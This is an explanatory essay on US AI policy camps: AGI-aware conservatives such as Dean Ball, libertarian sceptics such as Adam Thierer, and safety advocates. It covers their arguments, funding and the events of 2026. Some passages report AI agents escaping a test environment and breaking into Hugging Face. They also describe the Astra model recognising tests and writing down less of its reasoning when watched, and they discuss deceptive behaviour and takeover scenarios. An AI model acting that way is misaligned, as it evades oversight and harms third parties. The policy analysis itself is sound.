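# AGI-aware conservatism, libertarian sceptics and AI safety advocates: where they agree and what divides them

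## Three views of AI policy in the United States

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, American politicians, companies and researchers have argued over whether the most capable artificial intelligence systems need their own laws. California, Colorado and New York have passed such laws, and the White House has acted by executive order. In *The End of the AI Binary*, Frazier (2026) counted dozens of congressional hearings, perhaps hundreds, but no federal statute that puts checks on the release of AI models.

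Three groups of writers and organisations make many of the arguments about AI policy in the United States. AI safety advocates want government rules to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Libertarian sceptics oppose AI-specific regulation and doubt that catastrophe is likely, that human-level AI is near, or both. AGI-aware conservatives, a smaller group, think human-level AI is coming soon but still want the government to regulate lightly.

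That last combination looks odd, and Dean Ball is its best-known example. Ball was the main staff writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan in 2025. That December he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk, that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was "upwards of 80%, maybe 90%". In the same interview he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". But he regards AI-aided bioweapons research as "a real threat model, obviously", according to the summary by his interviewer, Wiblin (2025), in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*.

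Rob Wiblin asked Ball how someone with those worries could oppose most attempts to govern AI. Ball replied that regulation "invites path dependency". An early rule shapes later choices and tends to outlast the reasons for it. Since nobody can yet tell what form the problem will take, he fears that the country will lock itself into a bad arrangement and bring about the future it wanted to avoid. Safety advocates start from similar forecasts but conclude that the rules should come early.

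### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A system that could do the desk work of an accountant, a programmer and a lawyer as well as they do would plausibly qualify. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, would not, though Ball calls it a "narrow" superintelligence. Writers set different thresholds for AGI, so two people who give different years for its arrival may be predicting different systems. Ball uses AGI for "digital human-level intelligence" and superintelligence for something robustly better than humans in all cognitive domains. He thinks AI has arguably matched the average person in many areas already, and that it will match the best people in one to ten years, depending on the area.

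A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Legislators who want to regulate only these companies often use a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 operations. Such a threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but that number is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Trump's order of June 2026 instead defined "covered frontier models" by a level of advanced cyber capability.

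Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and its developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can withdraw it or switch it off, so a rule that works for one kind of model may be useless for the other, or amount to a ban on it.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The R Street Institute's *Impact Report 2025* credits the institute's own scholars with the idea. Floor preemption is milder because the federal statute sets only a minimum, and a state such as California could still require more.

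The remaining term is crux. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their policy conclusion. Many disagreements are not about cruxes. Suppose one analyst expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2040, but both would want the same audit law in either case. Settling the date would not change their positions on the law, so it is not a crux for either of them. It would be a crux for the second analyst if she would drop her support for the law on learning that AGI was decades away.

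One candidate for the crux comes from Wiblin, whose impression is that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is how plausible they find loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Ball fits this pattern, since he puts the odds of a model going rogue low, though above zero. But a good predictor need not be a crux, because temperament or party might produce both the forecast and the policy view. The real test is whether Ball would want a licensing agency if he were persuaded that models probably will go rogue. If he answered that the agency would do the job badly, his crux would be the competence of government.

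### Who belongs to which camp

The names of the camps are descriptions, and few of the people in them would put one on a business card.

AGI-aware conservatism, as a label for Ball's position, is based mainly at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank that began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs. FAI's chief writers on AI are Ball and Samuel Hammond, whom its *Samuel Hammond* page lists as director of AI policy and chief economist. Their views are not necessarily FAI's. Under the "open voice" policy set out on its *About* page, staff may disagree with one another in public, and FAI generally takes no position of its own.

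Among the libertarian sceptics, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has been the most visible advocate of preemption, and R Street's staff testified to Congress on the subject four times in 2025. Neil Chilson heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute. He was formerly chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, according to *About Neil* (2025), a biography in House of Representatives records. The Cato Institute and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University are also in this group. The sceptics' default is permissionless innovation, which means that people may try a new technology without prior approval and general law deals with the harms afterwards.

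The safety advocates hold the widest range of views. Some would be content with a transparency law, while others want development to stop. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for a ban on superintelligence in a debate with Ball that Shapira hosted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is known for forecasting rapid AI progress. Brad Carson co-founded Public First, which raises money for candidates who favour stricter oversight. The legislators Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York have written state AI laws.

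People often have ties to more than one of these camps. Ball and Hammond both worked at Mercatus before they became the leading AGI-aware conservatives. Ball also advises METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and whose work safety advocates often cite. He appeared with Kokotajlo on a podcast episode about overseeing the laboratories, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Kevin Frazier, who holds posts at both Cato and the Abundance Institute, combines libertarian scepticism with concern about AI's risks. In May 2026, after British government tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that releasing the strongest hacking tools into a country of undefended hospitals and water systems was a recipe for very bad outcomes. He objected to vetting by presidential decree and wanted Congress to create any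 mandatory regime, with sunset provisions and review dates.

Populist conservatives are easy to confuse with Ball's group because both are on the right, but their views differ. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the broadcaster Steve Bannon distrust the AI companies because of their power, their politics, and their effect on children and workers. Much of that complaint would still apply if AGI never arrived. Libertarians fear regulators more than the companies, and Ball went to work for one of the companies. Populists often take the same side as safety advocates on particular bills, for reasons that only partly overlap.

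The Trump administration contains several of these tendencies. According to The Business Times' *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?*, the administration treated talk of safety as a euphemism for censorship or a competitor's trick for most of its first year, and officials with security worries gained influence later.

### A short chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter that asks laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
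- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, Wiener's bill to put safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- July 2025: The Senate strikes the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the federal budget bill.
- 23 July 2025: Trump announces the AI Action Plan, whose recommendations Frazier describes as generally light-touch.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs an order that gives agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for contact with frontier developers before they release models, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, explain.
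- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department puts two Anthropic models under export control and the company says it must disable them for all customers, according to Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win the midterm elections, after two rival networks of AI donors have spent at least $117 million between them.

### Affiliations and money

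Ball has had ties to most of the institutions in this dispute. *Biography* lists a research fellowship at Mercatus, then the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), alongside a visiting fellowship at the Heritage Foundation. On 18 June 2026 he announced in FAI's *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would join OpenAI on 6 July as head of a new team called Strategic Futures, which reports to the company's chief strategy officer. The team's remit includes catastrophic risk, OpenAI's relations with the federal government and proposals for legislation. Ball told Axios in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that he saw a chance to shape a new kind of institution while it was still forming.

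Ball kept a non-resident fellowship at FAI, whose leaders called his move to OpenAI "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" (Graves and Bodach, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026). Critics were less favourable, and the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) includes an entry on him. The date of anything Ball has written therefore matters. He gave the 80,000 Hours interview seven months before he started at OpenAI, but whatever he has published since 6 July 2026 comes from an employee of a company that the rules would bind. His start there was not a complete break, because OpenAI also appears on FAI's own list of past and present corporate supporters and event sponsors.

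That list is unusually broad. It includes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another safety funder. It also includes DonorsTrust and the Stand Together Trust, part of the industrialist Charles Koch's network. The companies include Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. FAI took in about $20 million in 2025, four times its 2024 revenue. Foundations and nonprofits gave 56 percent of it, industry and venture capital 31 percent and individuals the rest, according to unaudited figures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026).

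The Foundation for American Innovation's (FAI) funding from AI safety donors is partly documented. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $552,500 in June 2023, according to its *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy*, and later a further $423,500, which its *Foundation for American Innovation Exit Grant* describes as a parting grant. Both were for policy work meant to improve AI safety. Because FAI has more than one donor, anyone who wants to explain its views by its funding first has to specify which donors.

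The libertarian organisations disclose less. R Street refuses government money, and its *About R Street* page names no donors. Contributions made up 99.2 percent of its $15.1 million revenue in 2024, according to the tax filings that ProPublica publishes. Grantable's *R Street Institute* profile, built from the filings of grant-making foundations, traces $28.3 million between 2018 and 2025, with the largest amounts from the Hewlett Foundation ($7.1 million) and the Knight Foundation ($2.1 million). That total is less than two years' revenue at the 2024 rate, so most of the money remains untraced. Foundation filings also would not show gifts from companies.

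In other cases the corporate link is documented. Google lists the Abundance Institute among the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its American policy team, though the list also includes Georgetown University and the digital-rights group Access Now. Dembicki's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* reports that Mercatus has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. Chilson used to work at Stand Together, which is also part of the Koch network.

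Safety advocates also have the backing of a frontier developer. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Its opponent, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation and drew $125 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The think tanks do not control these campaign funds, but the donations show that the industry has paid for both sides of the argument about regulating it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested.

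## The libertarian case against AI-specific regulation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues, as opponents of regulation usually do, that it makes things slower and more expensive. He also thinks a society that demands permission before each new technology will end up less safe, because it will learn less.

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, contrasts permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle, under which a technology generally must wait for a regulator's approval. He rejects precaution as the starting point for a whole technology but allows exceptions, accepting, for instance, that it may be right for pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

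### Safety by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave this view its classic form in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which argues that societies become safer mostly by trying things, getting some of them wrong and correcting the mistakes. Engineers, for example, learned what makes an aircraft safe largely from aircraft that failed, and nobody in 1910 could have written the modern safety manual. Wildavsky opposed the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try something until they have shown it to be harmless. Evidence of harmlessness comes mainly from trials, so a strict version of that demand would prevent people from learning what is safe as well as from causing harm.

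He added that the same technology often both causes and prevents injury. A regulator who blocks a drug spares some patients its side effects but leaves others with the disease, and only the first group would have had someone to blame. He also distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, which means keeping enough wealth, knowledge and flexibility to cope with whatever happens. He favoured anticipation where people can predict well and resilience where they cannot. This condition is important for AI because safety advocates and libertarians both say the technology's future is uncertain but draw opposite conclusions from that.

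Thierer makes a similar argument about AI. He lists the hidden harms of refusal as lost products, higher prices, slower growth, fewer jobs and less learning from experience. One of his examples is a proposal to make algorithmic systems unlawful by default, which would require developers to show that their technology is not harmful before deploying it. It is hard to see how the developer of a general-purpose language model could do this. People use such a model to draft letters, write software and ask about rashes, and they keep inventing new uses after its release, so nobody can test every use beforehand.

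He put the point more casually in Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer* in September 2023, saying he would "allow trial and error to work its magic". He credited Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which divides people into dynamists, who accept a messy and unknown future, and stasists, who would use law to hold the present or some preferred future in place. A Brookings Institution transcript (2023) lists him on a panel that week with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. He complained afterwards that the worried people he had debated there could not show conclusively how their fears would come true, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule.

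### What existing law can handle

In the libertarian account, general law holds AI developers responsible for harm once it happens. A company that lies about what its chatbot can do commits fraud. If it fails to take reasonable care and someone is injured, the victim can sue for negligence, and if it sells a defective product, it may be liable even without proof of carelessness. These rules apply to every industry, and courts adjust them case by case. On this view, supporters of an AI-specific rule must therefore identify a concrete threat and show that existing law doesn't cover it. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer called generally applicable regulation and broad-based taxes more sensible answers to worries about AI than government ownership.

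His view has unexpected support from the victim of an AI cyberattack. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026) reports that two months later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was asking for better enforcement of existing cyber law, adapted to AI, and doubted that new regulation was needed. But Delangue's business depends on open models, which a licensing regime might harm most, so he has his own reasons to dislike one.

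Adapting existing law could mean applying it to new cases or amending it. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If agents break into a server when no human told them to, a prosecutor will have trouble showing that anyone had that intent. Hugging Face could more plausibly sue OpenAI for negligence for failing to contain its agents. Congress could also amend the statute to make developers liable for what their agents do, but that would in effect be an AI-specific rule.

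Lawsuits are also slow. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School observed that the United States went three decades without a framework for social media and relied on tort liability instead, most recently in a $17 billion settlement between Meta and state attorneys general. A libertarian can cite the settlement as evidence that liability works, while a safety advocate can cite the three decades as evidence that it works too slowly. A more serious limit for catastrophes is that a court cannot collect more than a company owns. A developer that risks damage far beyond its own value therefore does not bear the full expected cost, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

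Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to the whole approach of stretching old laws to cover new technology. They compare it to the hasty patches that programmers pile up in bad software, and they want Congress to create an expert agency instead. One of their examples is the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models, which officials lifted within weeks after informal negotiations.

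That order is awkward for anyone who says that existing law suffices, because it was issued under existing law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Thierer calling it "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI", although he also blamed Anthropic for inviting controls. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected too, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). Their position is consistent only if "existing law" means rules that bind everyone and that courts apply after a harm, not every discretionary power a president has. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes their claim much narrower than "existing law suffices".

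### The nuclear example

Thierer's favourite cautionary example is nuclear power. "We have essentially 'precautionary-principled' nuclear [power] out of existence," he said in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. In a single sentence of his 2023 study, he claims that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation, citing J. Storrs Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?* Hall is a technologist with a strong thesis about regulation, so the claim is worth checking against the work of people who study reactor costs.

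Taken literally, the claim is false, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, but construction of new ones did collapse. Utilities' orders for reactors fell away in the mid-1970s, several years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, and high interest rates made any plant that took a decade to build much more expensive. Regulation was getting stricter in the same years, and builders sometimes had to redo finished work when the requirements changed. So the timing fits several explanations.

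In the best-known engineering breakdown of reactor construction costs, published in *Joule* in 2020, Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT found that "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour, contributed more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy inspectors, so these soft costs overlap with the cost of regulation. Containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. In a 2016 comparison across countries, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that construction costs fell over time in South Korea, which also regulates its reactors. This suggests that standard designs and stable rules matter at least as much as whether the builder needs a licence.

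So regulation deserves a substantial share of the blame, though there is no agreed estimate of how much. The record supports the warning that shifting requirements can make a technology uneconomic, but it does not show that prior approval alone did so. Thierer's example still has force because utilities burned coal instead. Coal smoke kills people, and more reactors would have meant less of it, which is the kind of uncounted harm Wildavsky had in mind.

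Nuclear power, however, never depended on ordinary liability law. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident, so Congress capped the industry's liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If the worst AI accidents are comparable, the nuclear example counts against the idea that general law can handle them.

### Three kinds of scepticism

Libertarians often oppose AI-specific regulation for different reasons. Some doubt the forecasts of very powerful AI. Others think such AI may come but doubt that it will be catastrophic. Others distrust the government, however great the danger turns out to be. Many writers, including Thierer, combine all three doubts, but different evidence bears on each.

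Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, exemplifies scepticism about forecasts. According to Townhall's *AI Regulation Has a Fundamental Problem* (2026), he wants policy to respond to the effects AI is having rather than to predicted ones, and he concludes, "We should do nothing about AI." He cites the economist John Cochrane's remark that AI shows up everywhere except in the productivity and labour statistics. That is a fair point against confident predictions of mass unemployment, but it is much weaker against worries about hacking or weapons, because a model can learn to break into a server without affecting employment figures. Basharzad's rule also makes no provision for a harm that is large when it first appears.

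Thierer is the clearest source for scepticism about catastrophe. When discussing proposals to limit computing power in the R Street Institute interview, he said that a more powerful system "isn't necessarily" a more dangerous one. He also thinks that the remedy for a risky technology is often more technology, such as better defensive software to counter better hacking tools. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, by Weiss-Blatt and co-authors from R Street and the Abundance Institute, treats much of the alarm as a "technopanic" and examines the incentives behind it, though it grants that AI raises many serious issues. Its analysis helps explain why people talk about doom, but it cannot settle whether doom is likely, since a person with a motive to exaggerate may still be right.

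Scepticism about government can be justified even if the other two kinds of doubt are mistaken. In his 2024 essay "AI Regulation is Unsafe", Maxwell Tabarrok took seriously both the risk that people will misuse AI and the risk that AI systems will act against human interests, but he argued that governments are poor stewards of either. In his view, politicians have little reason to care about long-term harm to the whole world and strong reasons to push AI forward for their own purposes. On this view, someone who fears AI should be more reluctant to hand it to the state.

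The libertarian magazine Reason makes a similar argument. Its *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* focuses on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and says that slowing AI by regulation or giving the government control of it would be dangerous and counterproductive. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) treats it as suspicious that officials discovered a threat in Anthropic's new model soon after a judge had temporarily blocked their attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Kevin Frazier expresses a milder form of the same distrust when he objects to vetting by presidential decree.

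Someone who doubts AI forecasts should change their mind if the predicted capabilities arrive, and someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe might do so after a serious enough accident. But Tabarrok could still oppose a regulator after both events, because his objection is to the regulator's incentives.

### When one error is final

Trial and error works only if someone survives to learn from the error. After an air crash, investigators recover the wreckage and other airlines keep flying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that existential risks offer no second trial, because the first mistake could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thierer, to his credit, quotes him on this.

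The objection applies whenever harm grows faster than people can correct it, even if extinction is not at stake. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, which discusses Thierer's position as one possible approach to regulation, gives two examples of experts misjudging exponential growth. In early 2020 some epidemiologists dismissed COVID-19 as less prevalent than flu, and for over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year, doubling about every three years. A policy of waiting for clear evidence will do badly when the evidence goes from slight to overwhelming in a few years.

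The long record of technologies that frightened people but turned out well is also less reassuring than it looks. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the most important risks from new technology may not have appeared yet. It also suggests that good governance may have kept earlier risks down, in which case regulators deserve some of the credit for the good record.

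Thierer points out that Bostrom himself concedes that halting technological development would require something close to an end to inventive activity everywhere, which Thierer regards as a catastrophe of its own. He argues that a society that blocks new technologies also loses the ones that would have protected it from other dangers, and that controls strict enough to stop powerful AI would require sweeping power over computing. In *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he calls authoritarian control of computation and science the very real existential risk and powerful AGI the hypothetical one. He also expects attempts at worldwide control to fail.

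These are good arguments against a global halt. They are much weaker against an audit or a duty to report accidents, which would leave nearly all inventive activity alone. Bostrom himself proposed limited curtailments, in which governments slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

Thierer told the R Street Institute that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Requiring high probability and immediacy could exclude some very large risks. If a system has a one in fifty chance of causing an accident that kills ten million people, the expected toll is 200,000 deaths. But the accident is not highly probable, and if it is five years away it is not immediate either. In his 2023 study, Thierer applies a looser test to killer robots. He calls the risks tangible, irreversible and catastrophic,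 and says that some precautionary regulation may be required, without asking for high probability or immediacy. If he applied this shorter list to AI in general, he would disagree with safety advocates mostly about whether the danger is tangible yet.

### Whether the events of 2026 changed anyone's mind

The danger became more tangible in 2026 with Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, and the Hugging Face attack in July. The leading libertarian writers mostly kept their positions.

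On 28 September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill to ban superintelligence in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). The bill would create a cabinet department for AI and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, so people who are not unusually firm libertarians could oppose it too. The response from Thierer's R Street colleague Mark Dalton is more informative because it deals with the incidents directly. In *Containment Failure* (2026), Dalton treated them as failures of operational security and concluded that the laboratories need better engineering and more security staff on their test teams, rather than more government oversight bodies. In Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026), Yael Ossowski likewise wanted to hold each company accountable under existing powers.

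James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth writer, was blunter in the subtitle of *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), where he grants that Mythos changed the political debate but adds, "It didn't change the right answer." When Will Rinehart writes in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) that Mythos "altered the calculus", he is describing a change in Washington, not in his own views.

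The closest thing to a shift in the libertarian position came from the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, both long associated with the Mercatus Center. Townhall lists them among the signatories of "We Must Act Now", an open letter of July 2026. The letter asks leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" for AI, according to Global News' *‘We must act now’ on AI’s economic impacts, says economists*. But it is four sentences long and mainly about jobs and living standards, so an economist could sign it and still oppose every safety bill in Congress.

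This steadiness is easier to understand in people who distrust government than in people who doubted the danger. Maxwell Tabarrok's argument can survive a rogue agent, which is no evidence that a regulator would do better. Dalton can say that the July attack was trial and error at work, since it exposed faults that engineers know how to fix. The attack was tangible and immediate, but it was also survivable, and Hugging Face's chief executive was on stage at a conference two months later. An attack on a hospital network or a power grid might leave less room for correction.

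## The safety advocates' case for early rules

Safety advocates want rules for advanced AI before accidents happen. They agree that people usually learn from accidents, but they think that after the worst ones it would be too late to use the lessons. Their argument depends on four claims: AI systems are improving quickly, some of the harm they could do would be permanent, competition pushes developers to spend too little on preventing it, and governments take years to build the means of control. If all four are true, a government that waits for proof of the danger will act too late. Anyone who rejects one of the claims can reject the conclusion, so each needs its own evidence.

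### Fast progress and permanent harm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, is among the most pessimistic groups in the field. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says that MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be if it took more than twenty. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195*, a November issue of his weekly newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

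The trends are easier to check than the forecasts. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. At the five-month rate, a capability grows about 28-fold during a two-year Congress. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank that generally wants more innovation, and they are less sure than Kokotajlo about what comes next. They see good evidence of progress towards AI that does AI research by itself, but they find it unclear how much this would speed up everything else or how dangerous it would be.

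Fast progress justifies early rules only if some mistakes can't be put right. Advocates worry most about loss of control because it might be permanent. Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wants Britain to lead the campaign for a moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he quotes a December 2025 report in which the British government's AI Security Institute described the worst case as a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

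Kokotajlo answers the libertarian faith in trial and error by arguing that the trials may not reveal the errors. A capable system with the wrong goals might realise that its makers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. The system would then be dangerous despite a long record of successful tests. Some evidence suggests that tests are becoming less informative. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could recognise a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of safety, but it does not show that Astra was hiding anything, since a model with good goals might also recognise a test.

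Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the federal government's AI testing office until 2026 and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the July attack on Hugging Face was a partial rehearsal for an AI takeover. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says the agents followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would, but did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over. A sceptic could reply that these differences matter more than the similarities.

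### Who pays for an accident

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. Suppose an AI company could test a model for an extra month before release, at a cost of $2 billion in lost sales. Suppose also that skipping the tests adds a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the cost of the delay, so the public would want the tests. But if the company is worth $500 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $500 million, or 5 percent of the expected harm. Because that is less than the $2 billion in lost sales, a manager who counts only the company's money will skip the tests.

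Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a company that waits alone loses $2 billion, most of it to a rival that did not wait, but would lose only $200 million if both waited. Each company has an expected loss of $500 million if it skips the tests, so both would do better if both waited. But neither will wait alone, because it would give up $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $500 million. A rule that binds both companies gets them the result they both prefer, which is one reason an AI company might sincerely ask for regulation.

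The conclusion depends heavily on the one in 1,000 figure. For the public, the tests in this example are worth their cost only if they reduce the chance of the accident by at least one in 5,000. If they reduce it by one in 100,000, they prevent $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $2 billion. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny can therefore agree that the externality gives companies a reason to be less careful than the public would like, and still oppose the rule.

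Rodriguez points out that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework attaches conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change, but OpenAI has still admitted in writing that a rival's carelessness can affect a company's own standards. But OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after it found how good Astra was at hacking, an expensive decision that Rodriguez calls admirable. She also reports that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

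### Why the work would have to start early

A government that decides to act needs people who can test a model and understand the results. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, describes Britain's AI Security Institute as the best-funded agency of its kind. The institute is about three years old and has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart gets $10 million.

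International agreements can take longer. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting strategic weapons in November 1969 and signed their first agreements in May 1972. Both could already count each other's missile silos by satellite, whereas engineers are still developing equivalent tools for checking what happens inside a data centre.

Fist and Khan are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they argue that their preferred way of doing it later will be impossible without preparation now. People who disagree about whether to stop can still agree to prepare for it. Christiano goes further and thinks developers should probably slow down already, until they and governments have the security and institutions to slow down when it matters most. Dean Ball argues against writing rules so early on grounds of path dependence, but that is a separate dispute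 about timing.

### From transparency to a halt

Advocates who accept the whole argument still want very different remedies, the mildest of which is disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish information about how they manage catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Its sponsors included Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student movement.

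Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, welcome the whistleblower protection but think the law relies on it too much. As they read it, a company must report an assessment of catastrophic risk for each model, but it need not describe a risk in detail or act on one until the harm has happened. Legislators also dropped protection for outside evaluators at the last minute, so a non-disclosure agreement can still silence them, even though they have the fewest conflicts of interest.

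Mandatory audits would give outsiders the right to check what AI companies disclose. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that six House members from both parties proposed in July 2026 that developers of the most powerful models submit to security audits by accredited private firms, and that California enacted rules for independent auditors in September. Some developers now support audits too. Kokotajlo told Der Spiegel in September that the companies' proposals for "a tiny bit of regulation, a few external auditors" are "safety washing" because they hardly mention slowing or ending the automation of AI research, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *KI-Forscher Kokotajlo fordert Stopp der KI-Entwicklung* (2026).

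Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model, or in some versions even train it, until a regulator approves. Licensing was popular among safety advocates in 2023, and Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended a licensing agency to the Senate that May. Few advocates make it their main proposal now, but a similar idea has returned. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing with a regulator that could bar the release of a model it found too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This is milder than licensing in one respect, because if the regulator does nothing, the developer can go ahead instead of having to wait for approval.

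A conditional pause specifies in advance what would make development stop. Development might stop, for example, when a model shows that it can copy itself to new computers and keep running there, and resume when the developer demonstrates adequate safeguards. The advantage is that nobody has to stop if the dangerous ability never appears. But the method needs tests that catch the ability in time, which is harder if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Fist and Khan suggest a softer version. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

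The most far-reaching proposal is an international halt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI report, compare four futures. Companies might continue under light regulation, the United States might run a national AI project, rival countries might hold each other back by sabotage, or governments might build an off switch and use it. They judge the risk of catastrophe acceptable only in the last. MIRI has since published a model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The treaty would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe uses of AI. According to MIRI's summary, it works mainly by limiting the scale of training and restricting some research.

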